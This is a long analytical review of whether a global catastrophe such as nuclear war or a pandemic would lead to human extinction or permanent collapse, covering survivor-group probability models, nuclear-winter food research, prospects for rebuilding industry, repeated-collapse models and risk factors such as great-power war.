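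A commenter on her post thinks a collapse in Case 1 makes little sense. Half as many people need half as much food, and they could use only the best farmland, oil wells and power plants. Farming and energy together make up about 15 percent of the world economy, much of it spent on luxuries, so many workers would be spare. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter replied that in a pandemic heading for 50 percent mortality, people in critical industries would probably stay at home, and the military could not replace them. This is a good reply, because the first argument assumes that the surviving workers would turn up.

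Even if the pessimists are right that collapse is more likely than Rodriguez thinks and that the famine after it would be worse, that doesn't mean everyone would die. Interdependence makes systems fail together, but people who survive the failure no longer depend on those systems. A village that grows its own food, for example, is in little danger from a power failure on another continent.

### How few people would be enough

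The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A commenter points out that biologists usually define the term to include a population's ability to withstand disasters, which would presumably raise the number. A population below the genetic minimum would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

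The minimum applies to people who can meet and have children together, so a thousand people scattered across the world in bands of ten would not satisfy it. This could matter in Case 3. If 800,000 survivors lived in evenly spread bands of ten, Rodriguez calculates that each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, England, to find another. For groups of 100, the area is closer to the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Her calculation ignores mountains and seas and assumes that people want to be found. But survivors would gather at rivers, roads and ruined cities, and could signal with fires or salvaged radios. Fear of infection might keep groups apart for years, but she thinks it very unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

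Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999 percent mortality, which leaves 80,000 people, and 99.9999 percent, which leaves 8,000. Damage to the climate or infrastructure would raise the risk further. The 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct at fewer than 5,000 survivors, so its definition covers most of the cases in which Rodriguez would expect extinction. Few disasters are likely to fall outside that definition while still killing at least 99,999 of every 100,000 people, because they would have to leave at least 5,000 alive.

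### The survivor-group calculation

Rodriguez supports her verdicts with a simple calculation. Suppose that 8 million people survive, a thousandth of today's population, and that they live in 800 separate groups of 10,000. Suppose also that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, which is much gloomier than she thinks reasonable. If the fate of each group is independent of the others, the probability that all of them die out is

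0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. In general, if there are *n* groups and each dies out with probability *q*, the probability of extinction is *q<sup>n</sup>*.

The probability of extinction depends heavily on how the survivors are divided. If the same 8 million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 percent. With eight groups of a million, it is 92 percent. Each larger group should be safer, but it would have to be much safer to make up for there being fewer groups. Ten independent groups of 10,000, each with a 90 percent chance of dying out, would all die out 35 percent of the time. Gathering those 100,000 people into one settlement therefore raises the risk of extinction unless the settlement's chance of dying out is below 35 percent. Rodriguez's highest plausible figures for the chance of dying out are 90 percent for a group of 10,000 and 80 percent for a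 group of 100,000. For the 800,000 survivors of Case 3, these figures give an extinction risk of about 1 in 5,000 if people live in groups of 10,000, and 17 percent if they live in groups of 100,000.

Rodriguez's calculation for Case 1 also starts with too many people. She divides all four billion initial survivors into groups, although she expects only 10 to 100 million of them to live through the fighting and hunger. A commenter suggested starting from the smaller figure. Ten million people in groups of 100,000 make 100 groups, and if each group has a 99 percent chance of failing, the chance of extinction is 37 percent. Starting from four billion, it would be practically zero. Rodriguez can still reply that 99 percent is far too high, but her calculation no longer shows that extinction would be unlikely even under such an extremely pessimistic assumption.

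The assumption of independence matters even more. Rodriguez says that her calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are correlated. A simple way to allow for this is to add a probability *c* that some shared cause kills every group. (This *c* has nothing to do with the one in Parfit's comparison of wars.) The probability of extinction becomes

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q<sup>n</sup>*

The table applies the formula to 8 million survivors, with *q* at 99 percent.

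| Groups | People in each | Extinction if *c* = 0 | Extinction if *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% | 93% |

With 800 groups, nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Even a *c* of 0.1 percent would contribute three times as much risk as independent failures. Adding more groups reduces *q<sup>n</sup>* but cannot bring the total risk below *c*.

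A shared cause can greatly raise the risk of extinction without killing everyone itself. Suppose 800 groups of survivors each have a 99 percent chance of dying out, and there is a one in ten chance of a winter harsh enough to raise that to 99.9 percent for every group. In the harsh winter, all 800 groups would die out 45 percent of the time, so the overall risk of extinction is about 4.5 percent. The possibility of such a winter raises the average chance per group only to 99.09 percent, and treating the groups as independent at that average would give an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,500.

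Rodriguez gives a 1 to 10 percent chance of extinction in Case 2. If 800 million people lived in groups of 10,000, there would be 80,000 groups. Even if each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is negligible. Her estimate must therefore mostly reflect the risk of something that affects nearly everyone, or else the possibility that she has misunderstood the situation. One commenter thought the range too high, since the world supported about 800 million people in 1750 and yields of some major crops have risen more than sixfold since then.

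Even the top of her range adds little to the chance that a global catastrophe leads to an existential one. Under the power law from the previous section, only about one in nine catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity also kill at least nine-tenths. If 1 to 10 percent of those ended in extinction and none of the milder ones did, this route would contribute between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, which is below the superforecasters' break-even rate of 1.9 percent for nuclear weapons. Nuclear winter could raise the contribution by making wars deadlier than the power law implies. Even so, Beckstead's argument would probably also have to rely on slower routes, such as a failure to rebuild.

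Three shared causes seem most relevant to these cases: nuclear winter, disease, and continuing war. A nuclear winter would hurt every group at once, though not equally. A pathogen that persisted in animals or the environment could reach groups that never meet. Rodriguez expects a disease that spreads only between people to die out among isolated groups, but the same isolation makes it harder for small bands to merge. In a continuing war, scattered survivors would be hard to find and kill with today's weapons, and people who can barely feed themselves would struggle to use those weapons. A commenter who otherwise finds Rodriguez too pessimistic worries about future wars with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered pathogen, and billions of drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers. Hostile AI systems could be a similar shared cause.

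### Food and refuge after a nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the shared cause that researchers have studied most. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after its stores ran out. They examined six war scenarios that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their models, more than 5 million tonnes of soot caused mass food shortages. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

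A famine that killed 5 billion people today would leave about 3 billion alive, tens of thousands of times the population at Rodriguez's tipping point. The estimate is also pessimistic in some respects because, as Jehn points out, Xia and colleagues assume no international food trade and only limited adaptation. Rivers and colleagues (2024), whose work Jehn reviews, modeled continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation, and concluded that people could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. But trade might well break down, and losing fertilizer, pesticides and other farm inputs could cut production by up to 70 percent. Some of that loss would add to the damage from the cold.

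The adaptation would rely on resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight or warmth. Examples include seaweed, hardy crops moved to new regions, greenhouse vegetables, and protein from microbes in industrial tanks. Jehn prepared the review with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that develops such foods. According to Jehn, no physical or technological barrier prevents humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter. The hard part is organizing production and distribution fast enough.

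This is encouraging for a world with working governments, but less so for one that has already collapsed, because people cannot run industrial tanks without industry. A commenter on Rodriguez's post adds that the crops most likely to grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter are now mostly planted far from there, so somebody would have to ship the seed. After a collapse, survivors would have to depend more on fishing, seaweed and whatever hardy crops already grew nearby. That would probably feed far fewer people, although it would not need to feed many to prevent extinction.

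Researchers disagree about how severe the winter would be. Jehn reports that published estimates range from no nuclear winter to a guaranteed one, largely because nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, predict milder effects, but others can't easily check their calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain. The more alarming studies mostly come from a small group of scientists and use the same climate data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

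The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews this research at the request of Congress. Its expert committee did no modeling of its own and left out fallout, so it gives no death toll to compare with Xia's. The committee finds that uncertainty grows at each step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while many earlier studies imagined wars with tens of thousands, more than now exist.

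But the committee also describes effects that might outlast the ten years of cooling Rodriguez allows for. The oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared, and changes to snow and ice might cause long-lasting ice-age conditions. Jehn notes that most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so they cannot rule this out. A long cold period would outlast any food stores, and survivors would have to find permanent ways to live with it.

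Islands are the most obvious refuges. Jehn cites work by Boyd and Wilson (2023) on how islands might withstand many of the effects of a nuclear winter. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez names New Zealand and the Pacific islands as good places to be, and mentions Chile for its long coastline and fishing. She argues that a catastrophe with survivors would almost certainly hit some regions harder than others, since one severe enough to strike every region equally would kill everyone. Some societies might then carry on largely unharmed, but they would still have problems. Jehn lists studies of how island nations would cope without imported fuel, and of New Zealand's loss of medicines if trade stopped.

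Refuges lower the chance that the winter kills everyone, but if only the people in them survive, all the survivors will be in a few places. Rodriguez recognizes that a single drought, epidemic or attack could be fatal to people confined to one part of Australia. Migration might also strain refuges, as a commenter suggests, if many hungry people still had ships and fuel to reach them. Several refuges on different continents would be much safer than one large one.

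### Disasters during the recovery

Rodriguez asks only whether collapse would kill the survivors fairly directly. She excludes cases where a second catastrophe causes extinction, whether soon afterwards or much later, and cases where humanity stagnates for centuries and then dies out. Her conclusions therefore cover only part of the chance that a collapse ends in extinction.

One commenter found it unclear whether Rodriguez's conclusions assume that no major war follows, since she discusses fighting among survivors in Cases 1 and 2 and the use of weapons of mass destruction in Case 2. The commenter broadly agrees with her conclusions if they exclude such wars, but is much less certain if they include them. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would use these weapons mainly because people without working infrastructure could hardly deploy them. But survivors who recover will regain some infrastructure,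 and they may be able to use old weapons again before they have restored treaties, chains of command or a stable balance of power. They may also want revenge on whoever they blame for billions of deaths, even when they have enough to eat.

The commenter concludes from this that a partial collapse, where some countries keep their electricity and their armies, might carry a higher risk of extinction than the total collapse that Rodriguez studied. More people would survive the first years, but someone could also start another war.

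## Whether survivors would rebuild an industrial civilization

If people survived a collapse but never rebuilt industry, humanity could still lose most of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a society as recovered if it regains the capacities a viable civilization needs, whatever institutions and technologies provide them, so factories that ran on charcoal and water power could be enough.

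Few people have studied this in detail. Between October 2019 and April 2020, Rodriguez, whose work on extinction after collapse appeared above, also wrote a draft on long-term stagnation. She published it more than two years later, warning that parts are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. The draft starts from a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and agriculture and live by hunting and gathering.

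### What rebuilding would take

Population would probably recover quickly. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez says that at 2.2 percent a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, the number of people would increase about tenfold in a century. She thinks a farming society without industry would need about 240 years for the same increase. That is about 1 percent a year, far above the long-run average for preindustrial farmers, but most of them lived on land that was already full, and survivors would have plenty of empty land. A commenter on her draft worries instead that birth rates have already fallen too low in the modern world and might not rise again.

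Farming should also return if the climate allows it, though a nuclear winter or extreme warming could prevent that. People invented farming independently in several regions within about 5,000 years of each other, after the last glacial period gave way to a stable climate some 11,700 years ago. Survivors would have a large head start because the crops are already domesticated, and seed vaults hold older varieties that people can replant each year. Wood ash and manure would supply two of the main nutrients. The third, phosphorus, is harder to replace because much of it washes away, but crushed bones would be enough on a small scale. Rodriguez estimates that with crop rotation and fairly simple tools, one farmer could support five other people.

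The survivors' biggest advantage over their ancestors would be books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books could last for centuries in a dry climate, but might rot within years in a humid one. If recovery took 2,000 years and a library lasted 300, somebody would have to copy the books before they decayed, so survivors would need to start printing again fairly early.

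Books also leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Rodriguez also mentions that spies obtained the designs for a missile technology during the Cold War, but their country could not reproduce it. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills because most learners end up worse than their teacher, as Joseph Henrich points out, and a small group may contain nobody who surpasses the teacher. Rodriguez expects some skills to disappear this way until the population grows, but she doubts that any critical occupation would be certain to vanish unless about 99.99 percent of people died.

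Japan is her best example of how fast people can copy technology once they want to. In the nineteenth century it sent observers to Europe to study new industries and bring machines home to take apart, and it modernized extremely quickly. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would also have machines to take apart, but they might have no working industrial country to visit.

Metals would be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because ruined cities contain huge amounts of refined metal. Survivors could also salvage precision parts. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a machinist who finds one good lead screw can use it to cut many more. Sulfur, which is used to make sulfuric acid, the most important industrial acid, would be harder to get. People have already extracted most of the easily accessible volcanic deposits, and getting sulfur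 from pyrite requires more chemistry.

Fuel is the most serious material problem because making steel, brick and cement takes a lot of heat. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls easily accessible fossil fuels a one-time endowment and concludes that a collapsed civilization could not industrialize again along the same path. Rodriguez is less worried. In 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Britain produced in 1850, but it used enormous machines that survivors would not be able to run. The amount of coal in the ground is more relevant, and Rodriguez said in the interview that one such mine holds more than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. That much coal could get industry started, at least for people nearby, but each year of mining leaves less.

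Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter, and Brazil still makes large amounts of it, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. An acre of managed woodland supplies roughly as much heat in a year as a ton of coal, so matching Britain's coal output in 1850 would have taken 50 million acres, nearly all of Great Britain. A much smaller world population would have far more forest per person, so charcoal might be enough for a modest industrial revival, though probably a slower one.

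Scientific institutions are the hardest requirement to assess. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead suggests that sustained progress may need enough scientists with tacit knowledge of original research, talented students to learn from them, innovators who can turn discoveries into technology, and supporting institutions. Relatively few places are strong in innovative science. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, he thinks progress might stall for decades or return permanently to its preindustrial pace.

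Rodriguez is more hopeful, because institutions and values often outlast physical things. Many modern norms come from old religions, and Western political institutions still resemble early Roman ones. But experimental science is only a few centuries old, so the long life of religions is weak evidence that it would survive. Her response to the fear that survivors would turn against technology is more convincing, because every group would have to reject it for centuries, while any group that didn't would gain wealth and military power.

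### Whether industrialization was bound to happen

David Christian told Beckstead that industrialization follows almost automatically once people accumulate enough knowledge. If he is right, survivors should manage it again. Christian points out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history, yet he thinks they developed along similar lines at different speeds. He also cautioned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability. His comparison is better evidence about the earlier stages of development than about industry, because the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had not industrialized before Europeans arrived.

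Joel Mokyr instead credits Europe's unusual scientific culture, in which people experimented, questioned authority, looked for laws of nature, and wanted to put their discoveries to practical use.

This is hard to settle from history because industrialization happened independently only once, then spread before any other society could industrialize on its own. Rome and China may have come close. Rome had growing trade, rising coal production and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Their failure to industrialize is compatible with Christian's view if they were unlucky, and with Mokyr's if coal, trade and clever machines were not enough.

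Mokyr's view is less discouraging about recovery than it first seems, because he is explaining how people came to invent these things. Survivors would already know that engines and antibiotics are possible and would have descriptions of how they work. For this reason, a commenter on Rodriguez's draft argues that recovery would be much easier than industrializing the first time, and that history is therefore a poor guide to it. But a society without a scientific culture might stop advancing once it had copied the old technology.

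### What ignorance can justify

This disagreement is part of why Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling that nobody knows how to care for. The comparison is a good reason not to call the chance of failure zero, but there is some evidence about how societies respond to severe damage. Hiroshima and Nagasaki lost about a third of their people and 90 percent of their buildings, yet Rodriguez found that trains were running again within about two days and that homes still standing had power within about a month. However, these cities could get help from the rest of Japan, and a collapsed world would have no such outside help. Colin Rust, a commenter on Beckstead's post, adds that the Black Death is usually thought to have brought survivors in Western Europe higher wages and more freedom. But rapid progress had not yet begun, so this is weak evidence about recovery today.

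Ignorance alone can't justify a substantial probability of failure, but for some hazards Beckstead needs only a small one. The superforecasters' break-even rate for nuclear weapons was 1.9 percent, so someone who dismissed their indirect risk would have to be well over 98 percent sure that humanity's long-run prospects would survive a nuclear catastrophe, which is a lot of confidence in a process nobody understands well. For AI the rate was 22 percent, and not knowing how progress works is a poor reason to think survivors would fail that often.

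### Estimates of the chance of recovery

Rodriguez guesses that if history restarted from the first farmers, industry would take an average of 10,000 years to appear. If Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did, the average might be 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster survivors would be, and multiplies the effects together.

| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
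|---|---|
| Salvaged goods and depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge and books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| Combined | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was very lucky. Institutions have the largest effect, though she calls her view of them "very speculative". Without that effect, the combined range is only about 0.5 to 9 times, and the first estimate becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years.

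A slow recovery is dangerous because a natural disaster might kill everyone first. Let *T* be the average time to recovery and *E* the average time to a natural extinction. If both events are equally likely to happen in any given year, the chance that recovery comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *T*)

which closely matches Rodriguez's results. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that *E* is at least 870,000 years. With that value, she puts the chance of recovery at about 97 percent even if it takes 33,000 years. If *E* were only 14,000 years, which is almost certainly too pessimistic, the chance would be 32 percent.

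This calculation assumes that industry always returns if people live long enough. It leaves out the possibility that a ruined climate or a lack of fuel prevents recovery for good, as well as what Rodriguez calls a food productivity trap, where people can barely feed themselves and so can't risk trying new farming methods. She lists several of these as ways she might be wrong. A 3 percent chance that something blocks recovery permanently would double the risk of failure in her 97 percent case.

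William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* also argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died, leaving 80 million. He puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95 percent, or 90 percent without easily accessible fossil fuels. In a post, MacAskill (2022) wrote that the exhaustion of fossil fuels was the exception to his optimism and cited an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who thinks it would be difficult to industrialize again without them.

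Toby Ord is more optimistic about resources. In *The Precipice* he argues that isolated peoples founded civilization at least seven times, and that survivors would find rebuilding easier because they would have domesticated species, tools and scrap metal. He also expects coal to be easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century, because survivors could use abandoned mines and stockpiles. But his seven cases are early civilizations, and none of them industrialized before Britain did.

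In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's chapter, Haydn Belfield reports that his own research also finds permanent collapse unlikely. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Rodriguez wrote her draft under Dartnell's supervision and drew heavily on conversations with Belfield, and MacAskill gave her guidance on the larger project.

Beckstead's argument may hold even if a collapse is unlikely to be permanent. On the power law described earlier, about one in five global catastrophes kills more than half of humanity. If those catastrophes, and no others, led to worldwide collapse, and MacAskill is right that 5 to 10 percent of collapses would be permanent, then 1 to 2 percent of all global catastrophes would lead to permanent collapse. That is close to the break-even rate for nuclear weapons and several times the rate for natural pathogens,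 but far below the rate for AI.

### Repeated collapse

A civilization that rebuilds can also collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization can cause its own collapse. A civilization that has recovered in this sense is therefore about to become capable of causing another collapse. According to the essay, very little research looks past this point. But Rodriguez mentions it in the interview, saying her main worry about slow recovery is a cycle of collapses that continues until a natural disaster kills everyone.

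A simple model of such cycles has four states. A civilization is *exposed* when it can wreck itself, *collapsed* after it has done so, *secure* when no single disaster can end it (perhaps because it has spread to other planets), and *lost* when it will never recover. An exposed civilization becomes secure with probability *s* and otherwise collapses. A collapsed one becomes exposed again with probability *a* and otherwise is lost. If these transition probabilities never change, the chance that an exposed civilization eventually becomes secure is

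*W* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*a*)

Suppose *a* is 95 percent, so that one collapse in 20 is permanent, and *s* is 10 percent. *W* is then 69 percent, and the chance of permanent loss is 31 percent. This is much higher than the 5 percent chance from a single collapse because most civilizations in this model go through several collapses before they are secure.

The odds might also get worse with each collapse. A comment on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that each civilization uses up resources, which makes rebuilding harder for the next one. In the table, *a* stays at 95 percent, while *s* starts at 50 percent and falls after each collapse.

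| Change in *s* after each collapse | Chance of security before any collapse | Chance just after the first collapse | Share of prospects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Falls by a fifth | 89% | 79% | 12% |
| Falls by half | 69% | 39% | 44% |

The chance of rebuilding after a collapse is the same in every row, so an estimate like MacAskill's could be correct and still leave out most of the damage. These numbers are illustrative, and *s* might not fall at all, because later civilizations could learn from earlier disasters and forests would regrow during a long gap. Rodriguez thinks enough resources remain for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

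*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, partly to estimate how often civilizations on other planets might be detectable. Each simulation covers 1,000 years. A civilization uses resources at a constant rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it regains a fixed fraction of its original resources and starts again.

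In one scenario, "Living with the Land", the society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then dormant for a century, recovers 60 units, uses them up in 24 years and collapses again. Over the whole period it is active about 38 percent of the time. In seven of the ten scenarios, the society collapsed in every run.

These results mostly follow from the numbers Blanco and colleagues chose. They say their values for the depth of collapse, the delay and the fraction recovered are "not based on empirical observation". Recovery always happens in the model, and always to the same fraction of the original stock, so the simulations can't show how likely a permanent failure is or whether the odds worsen with each cycle. The model is also little help in judging the value of preserving knowledge. Blanco and colleagues found that the amount of technology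 surviving a collapse made almost no difference, but in their equations technology has no effect on resource use, later collapses or the speed of recovery.

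## How a first catastrophe changes the risk of a later one

Even if humanity recovers from a global catastrophe, its chances of surviving the next one may have changed. Beckstead's argument partly relies on global catastrophes being risk factors, meaning that they make an existential catastrophe more likely. The EA Forum's entry on risk factors, which cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, defines a security factor as something that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A global catastrophe could be a risk factor if it left people weaker and more hostile to each other, or a security factor if it frightened them into preparing properly.

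### A longer period of danger

On GiveWell's blog, Beckstead describes a "risky stall", in which a catastrophe halts scientific progress for a long time and a second disaster kills everyone before progress resumes. The halt delays advances that would make humanity harder to destroy. For example, he expects the natural extinction risk to fall once people can settle space.

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *h* in each century, and the stall lasts *T* centuries. The chance that at least one happens during the stall is

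1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A stall of ten centuries carries a risk of 0.1 percent if *h* is 0.01 percent per century, and 9.6 percent if *h* is 1 percent. Both values of *h* are illustrative, but the lower one is close to the natural extinction risk that Rodriguez infers from the long survival of the genus *Homo*.

The higher value is more plausible for a world that has kept its weapons. Beckstead points out that inventing a technology is different from using and spreading it, so a society that can no longer do original science might still make weapons it already understands. He thinks a stall would be especially dangerous if it began after the next generation of biological weapons arrived.

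Some of this danger would have existed without the stall. If humanity would otherwise have needed two more centuries to reach safety, at 1 percent risk per century, it would have faced a 2 percent risk anyway, and taking ten centuries would add about 7.6 percentage points. If one global catastrophe in five caused a delay like that, the average catastrophe would add about 1.5 points. This is most of the superforecasters' 1.9 percent break-even rate for nuclear weapons, before counting any deaths from hunger or failure to rebuild.

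The formula's weakness is that it holds *h* constant. *What is existential security?* notes that even a very low yearly risk makes an existential catastrophe almost certain eventually, but only if the risk never falls. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* faces the same problem in estimating the risk of war. Great powers have fought each other about twice per century over the past 500 years, which suggests a 2 percent chance of war each year and an 80 percent chance over 80 years. The article gives lower odds, partly because nuclear deterrence and trade may have made such wars rarer.

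### A weakened world

A catastrophe could also make later shocks more deadly. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the most detailed example, which concerns solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. One method, spraying tiny particles into the stratosphere, might cost as little as several billion dollars a year, so governments that had failed to cut emissions could find it tempting.

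Particles put into the stratosphere to cool the planet fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. Greenhouse gases may continue to build up while the particles offset much of the warming. If a pandemic or nuclear war then left nobody able to replace the particles, temperatures would rise towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering. In the simulations that Baum and colleagues cite, they rise by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared.

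This second shock would hit people already struggling to feed themselves. Baum and colleagues imagine isolated farming regions that have run out of fuel and fertilizer. Farmers there might manage by hand in a steady climate, but under rapid warming they might not know what to plant, because the scientists who could forecast the weather would be gone. They might also lack seed for crops suited to the new conditions. In the worst case, no existing crop would survive a growing season. But heat waves don't strike every region every year, so stored food and trade between regions would help. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, but they call their discussion exploratory and give no probability.

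If many countries shared the spraying program, only an enormous initial disaster could stop it. According to Baum and colleagues, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, since the United States and other industrial countries kept their technological capacity. A smaller disaster could stop a program run by one country, but others could take over the spraying and phase it out slowly. The danger therefore comes from a collapse that leaves many people alive but disables every country capable of spraying for years. Few global catastrophes would be that severe, so this scenario mostly adds to the harm done by the worst ones.

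After a nuclear war, nuclear winter might set in while the geoengineering particles were falling out of the atmosphere. Survivors might face sudden cold and then rapid warming as both the smoke and the particles cleared. Cooling from the smoke would partly offset warming from the loss of the particles for a while, but farmers would have to adapt first to the cold and then to the warming.

*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a later study of solar geoengineering, reports that researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable such a rebound would be. However, geoengineering might also prevent damage such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and Baum and colleagues accept that a society spared this damage could better withstand the first catastrophe. The net effect on existential risk depends on how often a societal collapse would interrupt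 the program and how much harm unchecked warming would do.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, offer a more general way to think about weakened societies. They adapt a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external threat, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake, for instance, is dangerous where buildings cannot withstand it and people live near the fault. A first catastrophe might leave the hazard behind a later one unchanged but increase vulnerability and exposure to it. If risk is the product of the three, doubling both would quadruple the risk.

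Liu and colleagues also classify vulnerabilities by their origin. Some are part of being human, such as needing food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defense, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. People create others through carelessness, and Liu and colleagues include interrupted geoengineering and the world's dependence on a few staple crops in this group. Governments maintain some on purpose. For example, a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack makes deterrence more credible but also makes accidental war more likely.

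Liu and colleagues call the resulting disasters "boring apocalypses" because a society might decline slowly through several ordinary weaknesses, without a single spectacular event. This usefully corrects lists that treat each hazard separately. But they don't estimate any of the three terms in their formula, so it cannot show whether a typical catastrophe would raise later risk by 10% or tenfold.

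### One disaster provoking another

A first catastrophe can cause a later one. Jim Terry, in a comment included in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks [link]*, thinks this "seems moderately likely" and wonders why Beckstead left it out. A devastating biological attack might lead another country to build worse pathogens or military AI, and extreme climate change might lead governments to use poorly tested geoengineering.

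Beckstead discusses a slower version, in which a catastrophe ends the long decline in wars between states while technology continues to advance. He notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program during the Cold War. A similar program with better technology could eventually kill everyone, especially if humanity was already weak.

History offers some evidence that one catastrophe can make another more likely. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's post, argues that crises tend to cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. The Second World War in turn produced nuclear weapons. None of these events came close to ending civilization, but they suggest that disasters are not independent, which estimates that add up separate hazards can miss.

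War between great powers is the most studied example of a risk factor. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that such a war seemed "almost unthinkable" this decade, though less so over a century. He has since cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reason for greater concern. 80,000 Hours estimates about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

The fear of war can be dangerous even if no war breaks out. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension also makes it harder to cooperate on unrelated problems. For example, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan.

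*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, by the forum author poppinfresh (2022), gives a more detailed model, covering the United States, China, India and Russia. It estimates about a 35 percent chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 1 to 2 percent chance that great-power war leads to an existential disaster in that time. Ord's guess for great-power war is similar, at about a tenth of his one-in-six total risk.

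Nearly all of the risk in this model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. One way to measure a risk factor is to take the existential risk when the factor is at its worst and subtract the risk when it is absent. The table applies this measure to the model's estimates for new weapons, assuming they have been invented.

| | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone deploys the weapons | 5–30% | 30–70% |
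| Chance that deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |
| Combined risk, using the geometric mean of each range | 0.15% | 1.6% |

On these figures, war raises the risk from new weapons by about 1.5 percentage points, or elevenfold. Such a war has a 35 percent chance of happening, so it adds about half a percentage point to the expected risk. Using ordinary averages instead would give combined risks of 1.3 and 6.4 percent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Several academics whom poppinfresh consulted disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons increasing the tension that led countries to build them.

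The model's estimate of the risk from a second disaster after the war is much lower, about 1 in 10,000 even if a war happens. The reasoning is that few wars would severely weaken humanity without killing everyone, recovery would probably be quick, and disasters able to kill the survivors have been rare. This estimate seems too low. It is based partly on calculations by Rodriguez, who excluded second catastrophes from her analysis. The historical record is also a poor guide to a world with new weapons, which are the main danger in the same model. If a war doubled a 1 percent existential risk for a single century, it would add about one percentage point, a hundred times the model's estimate.

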